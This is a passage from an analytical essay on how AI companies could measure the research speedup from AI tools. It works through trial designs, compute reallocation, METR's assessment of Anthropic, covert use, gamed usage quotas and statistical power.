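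That correction assumes that carryover ends after one month. Internal tools can last for years, so output might never return to 10. Longer periods give earlier effects more time to fade, but *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) notes that switching less often makes it harder to keep the periods with and without treatment balanced over time. With only a few long periods, a new shipment of chips could easily coincide with a month when the tool is on. Bojinov and colleagues also warn that switchback estimates have a large variance, because their precision depends on the number of assignments.

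Their method also assumes that future assignments don't affect present output. Tossing the coin at the start of each month keeps researchers from knowing their next assignment, but those without the tool may still put off tedious coding in the hope of getting it back. This would inflate the estimated effect, as it does in a staggered rollout.

An AI company with several fairly separate departments could turn the AI tool on and off in each department on its own schedule. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) covers designs of this kind, in which experimenters usually group people so that interference between the groups is negligible. In most months, some departments would have the tool and others would not, so a new shipment of chips could benefit both groups. The company would have to deal with carryover within departments as well as any spillovers between them.

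## From a partial rollout to the speed of the whole company

Teams at an AI company also compete for compute, so a result that is correct for one team can be badly wrong for the whole company. A company has to order chips and build data centres long in advance, so its total compute is roughly fixed over a trial of a few months. Any extra compute one team gets for its experiments has to come from another team.

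### When compute follows the AI tool

Suppose a company has two equal research teams, and each team's output is

output = √(labour × compute)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function with a = 0.5. Each team starts with one unit of labour and one of compute, so each produces 1. The company then gives one team an AI tool that makes its members work four times as fast, which raises the team's effective labour to 4.

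The team with AI now has more experiments ready to run, so extra compute is worth more to it than to the other team. If the company sends compute wherever it adds the most output, it will move chips to the team with AI until an extra chip would add the same output in either team. With this function, that happens when both teams have the same compute per unit of effective labour, so the two units of compute split 4 to 1, with 1.6 going to the team with AI and 0.4 to the other.

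| | Compute (treated, control) | Output (treated, control) | Company total | Ratio in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team has AI | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | |
| One team has AI, compute moves | 1.6, 0.4 | 2.53, 0.63 | 3.16 | 4 |
| One team has AI, compute quotas are fixed | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both teams have AI | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4 | |

If compute moves to the team with the AI tool, the tool appears to make a team four times as productive. But giving the tool to both teams only doubles the company's output, from 2 to 4, because neither team can then take compute from the other. Comparing the treated team with its own past gives a factor of 2.53, which is still too high because the team has 60% more compute than it would have in a full rollout.

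A smaller trial has the same flaw. If one team in 20 gets the tool, that team has about 3.5 times its old compute and produces 3.73 times its old output, which is again four times as much as a control team produces. The company may still conclude that the trial did the other 19 teams no real harm, because they lose only about 7% of their output.

The figure of 4 is a useful measure of the rise in effective labour, or researcher uplift, but it does not measure the speedup of the whole company. The trial would produce the same figure under any production function in which doubling both labour and compute doubles output, as long as compute moves to its best use.

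Fixed quotas correctly measure the effect on the whole company because they give the treated team the compute it would have after a full rollout. In the example, they reduce the company's output during the trial by about 5% (3 instead of 3.16). If the company has already let compute move between teams, it can correct the result by dividing it by the ratio of the teams' compute raised to the power 1 − a, here 4 / √4 = 2. This requires records of each team's compute and a value for a. A company that ran one part of its trial with quotas and another without them could estimate a by comparing the two results. In the example, the results are 2 with quotas and 4 without, and 2 = 4^a only if a is 0.5.

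A randomised-saturation design, which gives departments different shares of access, works only if each department has its own compute budget. If departments draw on one pool, those with the tool take compute from those without it, and a comparison of the two groups again gives 4.

### How freely compute moves

The example assumes that compute moves freely between teams, and OpenAI has published a case in which it moved quickly between projects. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI analysed workloads for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the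 fall. These figures imply that total allocation fell by only about 2%. A security rule caused the shift, not a difference in AI tools, but the case suggests that chips at an AI company do not stay idle for long.

Compute can move between teams without a manager deciding to move it. If teams submit experiments to a common queue and the team with AI submits four times as many, it gets four-fifths of the chips. Where managers set budgets every few months, less compute will move during a trial. If the teams in the example ended up with 1.3 and 0.7 units, the trial would measure a factor of 2.7.

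The example also assumes that the AI tool uses no compute, which is increasingly unrealistic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at the company's list prices. If running agents for everyone took a tenth of the chips away from experiments, the full rollout in the example would multiply output by 1.9 instead of 2. Quotas should therefore cover the compute used by agents as well as by experiments. Otherwise the treated teams get extra chips that the company could not provide for everyone.

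A company's total compute isn't fixed over several years. A tool that makes each chip more productive gives the company a reason to buy more chips, and a trial with fixed compute quotas leaves out the progress the extra chips would bring.

### Whether labour can replace compute

The example's last major assumption is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. The table shows what a full rollout would do to the company's output at other elasticities, with labour and compute still equally important at the start.

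| Elasticity | Output if AI makes researchers 4 times as fast | Output if AI makes them 40 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2.6 | 2.3 | 15 |

At any elasticity above zero, a trial that lets compute move to its best use would measure 4 in the first case and 40 in the second, so the company can't use the result to determine which row it is in.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two models and got opposite answers. The first counts all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of about 2.6, so labour and compute can largely replace each other. The second accounts for the growing size of state-of-the-art models and gives an elasticity of about zero. They adjusted for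 model size because a company with ten times as many chips can't run any more full-size experiments if its models are also ten times as large.

Which model is better depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from small models usually hold for large ones, clever researchers can save a lot of compute. Otherwise, they have to run the large experiments, however fast they work. Four companies over ten years also provide very little data, and most of those years came before AI did much of the research.

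Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which lies between the two, with an elasticity of 1. Kwa calculates that, under this formula, AI would double the pace of research only if researcher uplift reached about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. With Redwood Research's alternative labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, doubling would require an uplift of 10 and 2.7 respectively.

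Growth in compute can also hide how much AI contributes. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's formula raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year even without AI. If compute rose eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of 2. A trial could separate the two effects as long as both groups' compute quotas grew at the same rate.

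### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Without such trials, estimates for whole companies rely on trends. METR published the most detailed outside assessment on November 5, 2026, after eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

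The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's models have climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all companies gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations from METR for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

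METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then have sped up the company as a whole by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the same share would give a factor of about 1.3. The true factors may be slightly higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period.

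METR compared Anthropic with its own past and had no control group, so the comparison shows that the pace changed but not why. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which removes one obvious alternative explanation, but it also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%.

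Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It links that change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace even if AI does little of the research.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph to test other explanations. The scores also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment quotes 11 researchers, and two of them mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another favoured a cause other than AI that Anthropic redacted. The scores are also noisy enough that the change of pace could partly be chance. Even so, dprkay's best guess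 is that the pace has now roughly doubled, after being closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are the best published evidence against a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could fit this pattern, but later internal models do not. The result still surprised some experts, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

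Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The two estimates are not independent, because METR worked largely with Anthropic's data.

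### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled a whole company's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the uplift that METR's finding implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The estimate starts from the two sources of better models, larger training runs and better algorithms. Better algorithms act as compute multipliers because they let a company get the same performance from fewer chips. Suppose a third of progress used to come from larger training runs and two-thirds from algorithms. If the total pace doubles while training compute grows as before, algorithms have to supply 5/3 of the original pace instead of 2/3, or 2.5 times as much. If larger runs used to supply half of progress, algorithms would have to improve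 3 times as fast. Cotra gives a similar range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments, and Cotra weights the two equally in a Cobb-Douglas function. As in the example with two teams, labour then has to rise by the square of the increase in output, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

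Finally, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and new compute made up for this. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the uplift needed is about 10, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

The method magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for several of METR's estimates, assuming that a third of progress used to come from larger training runs and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

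| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2.9 | 3.85 | 15 |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the uplift needed falls from 6.3 to 3.7. The uplift needed also depends on the production function. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would be 5.3 instead of 6.3. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift would be enough, because even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of algorithmic progress. Anyone who believes compute limits research this much has to doubt either METR's estimate of the pace or its view that AI is the main cause.

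Cotra notes that an uplift of 10x is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12x. This agreement only weakly supports the 10x figure, because the reports have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's March poll.

Anthropic could test this chain of reasoning with a trial that gives some teams its current models and others the models it had in October 2025, the date from which METR measured the acceleration. If compute moved freely, the trial would measure researcher uplift directly. A result near 3.7 would fit METR's view that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. Under the same assumptions, a result of 1.5 would mean that AI caused only about 30% of it, and finding another cause would become urgent.

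### Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Much of OpenAI's own report, published on November 18, 2026, concerns the work that researchers hand to coding agents. According to The Rundown AI, agents needed no human intervention to finish 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before.

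The agents improved and researchers also changed what they delegated, so either change could have contributed to the rise in success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An equal mix of the two would give a success rate of 52%, while seven checks for every three coding tasks would give 63% with the same agents. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its March and October agents the same set of tasks, which would not require anyone to work without AI.

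The most direct evidence on productivity comes from a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative was to have no agents, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without them, so each of the six does the work of 1.67 people. But a smaller team also spends less time on coordination, so researcher uplift would be somewhat below 1.67.

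That is far from the uplift of 10 that Cotra infers for Anthropic. The two companies may differ, respondents may have thought that losing colleagues for three months would do lasting damage to their projects, or one of the figures may be wrong. OpenAI could test the trade by comparing teams of six that have agents with teams of ten that don't, giving both the same total compute. This would measure actual results instead of relying on a hypothetical choice, though OpenAI would have to find enough researchers willing to work without agents.

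Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

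Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, later gave a different impression. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between his statement and the earlier one. The two statements may also be compatible, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without changing the trend.

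A steady trend is no better than an accelerating one as a guide to what would have happened without AI. If harder problems would have slowed Google DeepMind's progress by 20% and AI sped it up by 25%, the two effects would cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and the index would keep rising at its old rate. Google DeepMind would then see no speedup, even though its progress would have slowed without AI.

Benchmark indices may also be a poor guide to research in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. By extrapolation from benchmarks, the best models in September should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The length estimated from OpenAI's data is roughly 12 minutes, and from Google's roughly 9, so the forecast is 133 and 177 times as long. These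 figures measure the length of task that agents can do reliably, and researchers can still gain from an agent that often needs help. But the gap is a reason to doubt that a doubling on Anthropic's index means a doubling in the pace of research.

A trial at Google DeepMind would compare teams working at the same time, so harder problems would slow both groups alike. With fixed compute quotas, the 25% gain in the example would appear as a difference between the groups, even though the company's index rose no faster than before.

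## Refusal, covert use and the cost of withholding AI tools

Comparing researchers with and without AI requires people who are willing to work without it. METR had trouble finding them when it repeated its early-2025 trial with newer tools. Some programmers refused to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the trial. In its progress report, METR calls the method "now unreliable".

### METR's late-2025 follow-up

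METR (2026) started the follow-up in August 2025 and kept the original design, which randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The data cover 57 programmers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, and cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

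| Programmers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the results show that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up a little, though neither of the later results rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the study was missing the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most. More programmers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours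 with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Even a few such tasks can change the result. A programmer might have ten tasks, with AI cutting the time by 5% on eight of them and from 20 hours to 2 on each of the other two. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses, the average time saving across all ten is 39%. If the programmer withholds the two 20-hour tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Randomisation can't prevent this, because the programmer removes the tasks before they are assigned.

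Other tasks were never finished after being randomly assigned. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If people abandon the tasks that take too long, the remaining tasks without AI are the quick ones, and AI looks less useful than it is. Programmers who used agents also found it hard to report how long they spent on a task, since they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

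METR describes its estimate as a likely lower bound, but at least one problem could bias it upwards. Some programmers said they had started choosing tasks that suit AI agents, so the trial would measure a larger speedup than AI would give on their old work. METR also can't tell how much of the refusal was due to the lower pay, because the pay and the tools changed together. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

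*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast before randomisation that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's view of the missing tasks, since programmers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals. The estimated speedup also varied between programmers, up to 25%.

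To see how much the missing data might matter, TFD assumed that half of all programmers and half of all tasks were missing, and that their speedups were near the top of the range in the data. The estimate rose to about 20%. Half is probably too many, since METR thinks that a minority of programmers and tasks were affected. But the speedups on the missing tasks could be much larger than any in the data. For example, cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 would save 90% of the time.

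### Setting limits on missing results

Analysts can calculate the highest and lowest effects that missing results allow, instead of guessing what those results were. The simplest version works for any outcome with a fixed range, such as whether a task takes less than four hours. Suppose a trial assigns 100 tasks to each group. With AI, programmers finish 70 of them within four hours. Without AI, they finish 40 within four hours and 40 more slowly, and 20 have no recorded result. If all 20 would have taken less than four hours, the control group's share is 60%, and if none would have, it is 40%. AI therefore raises the share by between 10 and 30 percentage points. The gap between the limits always equals the share of missing results, so a trial that loses half of its control tasks provides very little information about AI's effect.

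Task times have no upper limit, so they need a different method. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, assume that people would also finish with AI any task they would finish without it. Suppose programmers finish all ten tasks with AI, in 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 12 hours, but only eight of ten without AI, in an average of 5 hours. This implies that programmers would have abandoned two of the ten AI tasks if they had not had AI, but nobody knows which two. Dropping the two longest gives an average of 2.5 hours, and dropping the two shortest gives 4.75. For tasks people would finish either way, AI therefore saves between 5% and 50% of the time. The method gives no estimate for the tasks people would abandon without AI, which may be where it helps most.

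Neither method covers tasks that programmers never submitted. To count those, the company would need a list of everything people planned to do. If programmers withheld a fifth of their tasks and AI saved an average of 6% on the rest, the average saving over all tasks could be anywhere from 5%, if AI saved nothing on the withheld tasks, to 23%, if it saved 90% on them.

### When people in the control group use AI

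An AI company can order its staff to take part in a trial, but some may then use AI in secret. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates how common secret use was in an online experiment where all participants were told not to use outside help. In the control group, 31% of participants left the page during the task. The researchers found direct signs of AI use for 6% of the group, and another 7% had sudden jumps in word count like those of participants using the experiment's AI assistant. An AI company can log the use of its own models, but it may not notice someone using a competitor's model on a personal phone.

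Covert use narrows the gap between the groups. Suppose that 90% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group use AI, and that they finish 70% and 55% of their planned experiments on time. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference of 15 percentage points. Assignment changed AI use for only half of the people, however. If it affected results only through AI use, that half must account for the whole difference, and the effect on them is

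complier effect = difference in results / difference in use = 15 / (0.9 − 0.4) = 30 points

Compliers are the people who use AI if the company assigns it to them and don't use it otherwise. The formula also assumes that nobody does the opposite of their assignment. The table gives each type of person an invented effect.

| Type | Share of people | Effect of AI on them | Contribution to the 15 points |
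|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI whatever their assignment | 40% | 50 points | 0 |
| Compliers | 50% | 30 points | 15 |
| Never use AI | 10% | 10 points | 0 |

Some people use AI whichever group they are assigned to, so their gains cancel out when the groups are compared. In this example they gain the most, and the average effect over everyone is 36 points. If they gained only 10 points, the average would fall to 20, but the trial's results would be the same. At an AI company, the people who break a ban may well be those who have built their work around AI agents, so the complier effect would leave out the researchers who matter most to the company's pace.

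Dividing by the difference in use also magnifies the uncertainty. In the example, it doubles the standard error. If use were 95% in one group and 85% in the other, the standard error would be ten times as large. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 programmers. It estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26%, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Low take-up was one reason the range was so wide. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up. Reminder emails later raised this to 42.5%, but the trial ended early because people in the control group had started asking for Copilot too.

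"Use" can also mean anything from asking one question a week to running agents all day. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer-service staff, reports an average usage rate of only 29% among those with access, and estimates the effects of access and of use separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. It recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result and the complier effect as a check.

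### Usage logs that people have gamed

Logs can also overstate use, especially if a company rewards it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device firm that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Repeatedly missing the quota led to a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12% were exactly 200 and 95% were no higher than 220. Employees sent more than twice as many queries per day at the end of the month as in the first half. Of all queries, 31% were word-for-word repeats or unrelated to work.

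The firm later lowered the target to 100, and its branches switched at different times. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 29 per employee a month, and about 90% of the reduction was in repeated or off-task queries. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%. This increase is less certain than the fall in repeated or off-task queries, because the branches did not switch at random and the sales data cover only eight of them.

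Staff at technology companies game usage targets as well. HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*, which relays a report by the Financial Times, describes employees running needless AI tasks to raise their scores. If employees at an AI company did this during a trial, the company's estimate of the complier effect would be wrong. Suppose that in the earlier example, the 90% of the treatment group counted as users included 20 percentage points who only generated junk. Real use would be 70%, and the complier effect would be 15 / (0.7 − 0.4) = 50 points instead of 30.

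The company could suspend such targets during the trial and read a sample of the queries. Gong and colleagues had an AI model sort queries by their relevance to work, and its ratings agreed well with those of human judges (a kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### What a control group costs

A company loses some research output when it takes AI away from part of its staff. If a control group of 50 researchers works without AI for six weeks (300 researcher-weeks) and researcher uplift is U, each of them loses a share 1 − 1/U of their usual output. The last column of the table assumes that the company has 500 equally productive researchers, that other teams use any compute the control group leaves idle, and that research output is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

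| Researcher uplift | Share of output lost | Researcher-weeks lost | Delay to the company's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 69 | 0.5 days |
| 3 | 67% | 200 | 1.6 days |
| 10 | 90% | 270 | 2.1 days |

Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for Anthropic lies between the first two rows, and Cotra's rough figure is in the third. If a researcher-week costs the company $20,000, the losses in the first two rows come to about $1.4 million and $4 million. The company offsets some of this because the control group runs no agents. If each member would otherwise use $2,400 worth of agents a day, as the median OpenAI researcher did in October, the company saves about $3.6 million at list prices over 30 working days.

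Withholding AI tools would do much more harm if the next model depended on the control group's work. With an uplift of 3, the group would finish only two weeks' worth of its usual work in six weeks, and the model might arrive four weeks late. A company could avoid this delay by choosing only teams whose work could wait, but the result might not apply to its most important projects.

These figures suggest that an AI company could absorb the losses from one trial without AI, even if uplift is high. Persuading researchers to take part may be harder, since at an uplift of 3 each of them would lose four weeks of progress on their own projects.

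### Cheaper comparisons and the questions they answer

With an active comparator, the control group keeps an older model, as in METR's fixed-task pilot. If the new model makes researchers 1.2 times as fast as the old one, 50 people lose 50 researcher-weeks over six weeks instead of 200. They also have less reason to cheat. But the trial measures only what the new model adds. A company could multiply the results of successive trials, so that four steps of 1.2 make about 2.1, but if each estimate is typically off by 10%, the product will be off by about 20%. The product also gives the total uplift only if the first trial compares a model with no AI.

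Randomly delaying access makes this comparison a routine part of each release. When a new model is ready for internal use, the company randomly chooses which teams get it first, and the others keep the old model for another two weeks. At a gain of 1.2, making 50 researchers wait loses about 17 researcher-weeks of work. If the company draws a new order for each release, most teams would get some models early and others late, which helps separate the effect of the models from differences between teams. The third company in the study by Cui and colleagues did something similar with Copilot, inviting teams in random order so that some had it six weeks before others. Such trials measure a model's benefit in its first weeks but miss gains that take longer to appear.

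An encouragement design leaves everyone free to use AI but randomly selects some people to receive encouragement, such as training or reminders. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) randomly encouraged some British adults to use ChatGPT on a set of tasks and discouraged others, and found that using it raised productivity on every task. This design estimates the effect on people who change whether they use AI in response to encouragement, and an AI company has few such people left. If training raised use from 90% to 95%, the estimate would depend on one person in twenty. The company would learn more by encouraging a particular way of working, such as running several agents at once, and measuring its effect.

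Short, well-paid trials are the most direct way to compare AI with no AI, and METR suggests them to reduce refusal. Its survey of technical workers asked how much they would want to be paid to give up their AI tools. A company could ask its researchers the same question before a trial, then offer them bonuses of randomly chosen sizes. If the measured effect of AI is larger among participants with larger bonuses, the researchers who would refuse a small bonus probably gain more from AI than those who would accept it.

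A short trial without AI can exaggerate its effect on productivity because people can postpone work until the trial ends. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users of AI in South Korea went without it for four working days. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, and some accepted lower quality in their reading and writing. One student would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. The study was small and did not measure productivity, but postponed work would clearly distort a trial that did. If people normally finish ten tasks a week and could finish eight without AI, but save three of those for the following week, AI would appear to multiply their output by 2 instead of 1.25. Measuring output for some time after AI returns would correct part of this error.

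Outages avoid the problem of refusal, because nobody chooses to take part. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) measures releases of new trading software on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records each release. Wu compiled 709 disruptions to AI models, each lasting between one hour and a day. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level. It was equally low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as usual, which suggests that the outages affected the writing of code and not the market.

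The rebound means the outages only delayed some releases, so the fall on the first day overstates the lasting loss. Wu also could not see which operators used AI or whether they switched to another provider. An AI company could see both in its own logs, and could study past outages at almost no cost. It would learn how much its researchers' daily work relies on AI, though outages that happen when demand is high may fall on unusually busy days.

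### Dependence and benefit

Trials that take AI away measure how well people work just after losing it. Company-wide acceleration depends on how well they would work if the company had never had AI tools. Without them, the company might have hired more programmers, kept its code simpler and written better documentation. Researchers would also have stayed practiced at tasks they now leave to AI.

Suppose a team runs 20 experiments a month with AI and would have run 10 if AI tools had never existed, so AI has doubled its output. When the company withdraws the tools for a trial, the team runs only 7, because its code is full of parts that nobody on the team wrote or fully understands. The trial then gives a factor of about 2.9. That is the right number for estimating how much output the company would lose in a long outage or a security ban, but it overstates how much AI has sped up the team.

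The trial can also underestimate AI's effect. If the team keeps the scripts and methods it developed with AI, it might still run 13 experiments, and the trial would give a factor of only 1.5. Wu cites a similar finding from customer support, where workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output when Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. But those programmers had had the tool for only a few months, and it was much weaker than today's agents.

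A longer trial can partly separate the effects of dependence on AI from the benefit of using it. If the control group's output rises from 7 experiments in the first month to 10 in the third, much of the initial loss came from readjusting to work without AI. But a three-month trial would hold back the group's research for twice as long as a six-week one, and some changes would take longer still to reverse. A team can relearn how to debug its own code in three months, but not rewrite everything its agents have built.

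## Statistical power with few teams and a few very large results

Even a large AI company has a limited number of research teams, and many of them can't spare several weeks for a trial. A trial that assigns whole teams may therefore include only 20 teams, or only 8. Its statistical power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if the tool has a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if a tool with no effect would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

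### What 8 or 20 teams can detect

Teammates' output tends to rise and fall together, and so does the output of teams in the same department. Statisticians call a group like a team or a department a cluster. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between clusters. If teams are the clusters and ρ is 0, teammates' output is no more alike than that of people from different teams. If ρ is 1, everyone in a team produces the same amount, and a team of ten provides no more information than one person.

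For J teams of n people, half of them with the tool, the formula in J-PAL's *Power calculations* becomes

MDE = (t₁ + t₂) × σ × √[(4/J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]

MDE is the minimum detectable effect and σ is the standard deviation of output between people. t₁ and t₂ are critical values of Student's t-distribution, one for significance and one for power. Their sum is about 2.8 in a large trial, 2.96 with 20 teams and 3.35 with 8. The sum is larger in small trials because researchers have to estimate the noise from few teams.

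Suppose teams have ten people, ρ is 0.2, and the logarithm of output has a σ of 1. With that σ, someone one standard deviation above the average produces 2.7 times as much as a typical colleague, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. If output is lognormal, a σ of 1 makes its standard deviation 1.3 times its mean. Cui and colleagues found a ratio of 1.7 for weekly pull requests at Microsoft, though part of that comes from each person's output varying from week to week.

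With 20 teams, the square root is 0.237 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.70 log points, which is a doubling of output. With 8 teams, the minimum detectable effect is 1.25 log points, which means output 3.5 times as high. The smaller trial would usually fail to detect a tool that doubles a team's output.

Making teams larger adds little statistical power. Doubling the size of all 20 teams lowers the smallest detectable effect from 2.0x to 1.9x, while doubling the number of teams lowers it to 1.6x. To detect a gain of 25%, the company would need about 180 teams of ten.

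The result also depends on ρ, which the company would have to estimate from its own records. Jakiela's lecture slides, *Clustering*, list values of 0.01 and 0.04 for the assets and bank borrowing of people in neighbourhoods of Hyderabad. Members of a research team probably have more in common than neighbours do. With 8 teams, the detectable effect is 2.4x if ρ is 0.04 and 5.8x if it is 0.5.

### Using earlier records and more months

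An AI company can get much better precision from the same teams by measuring them repeatedly. Let c be the correlation between a team's log output in any two months. With m months of records from before the trial and r months during it, adjusting for the earlier records multiplies the variance of the estimate by

(1 + (r − 1)c)/r − mc²/(1 + (m − 1)c)

The table uses a c of 0.5.

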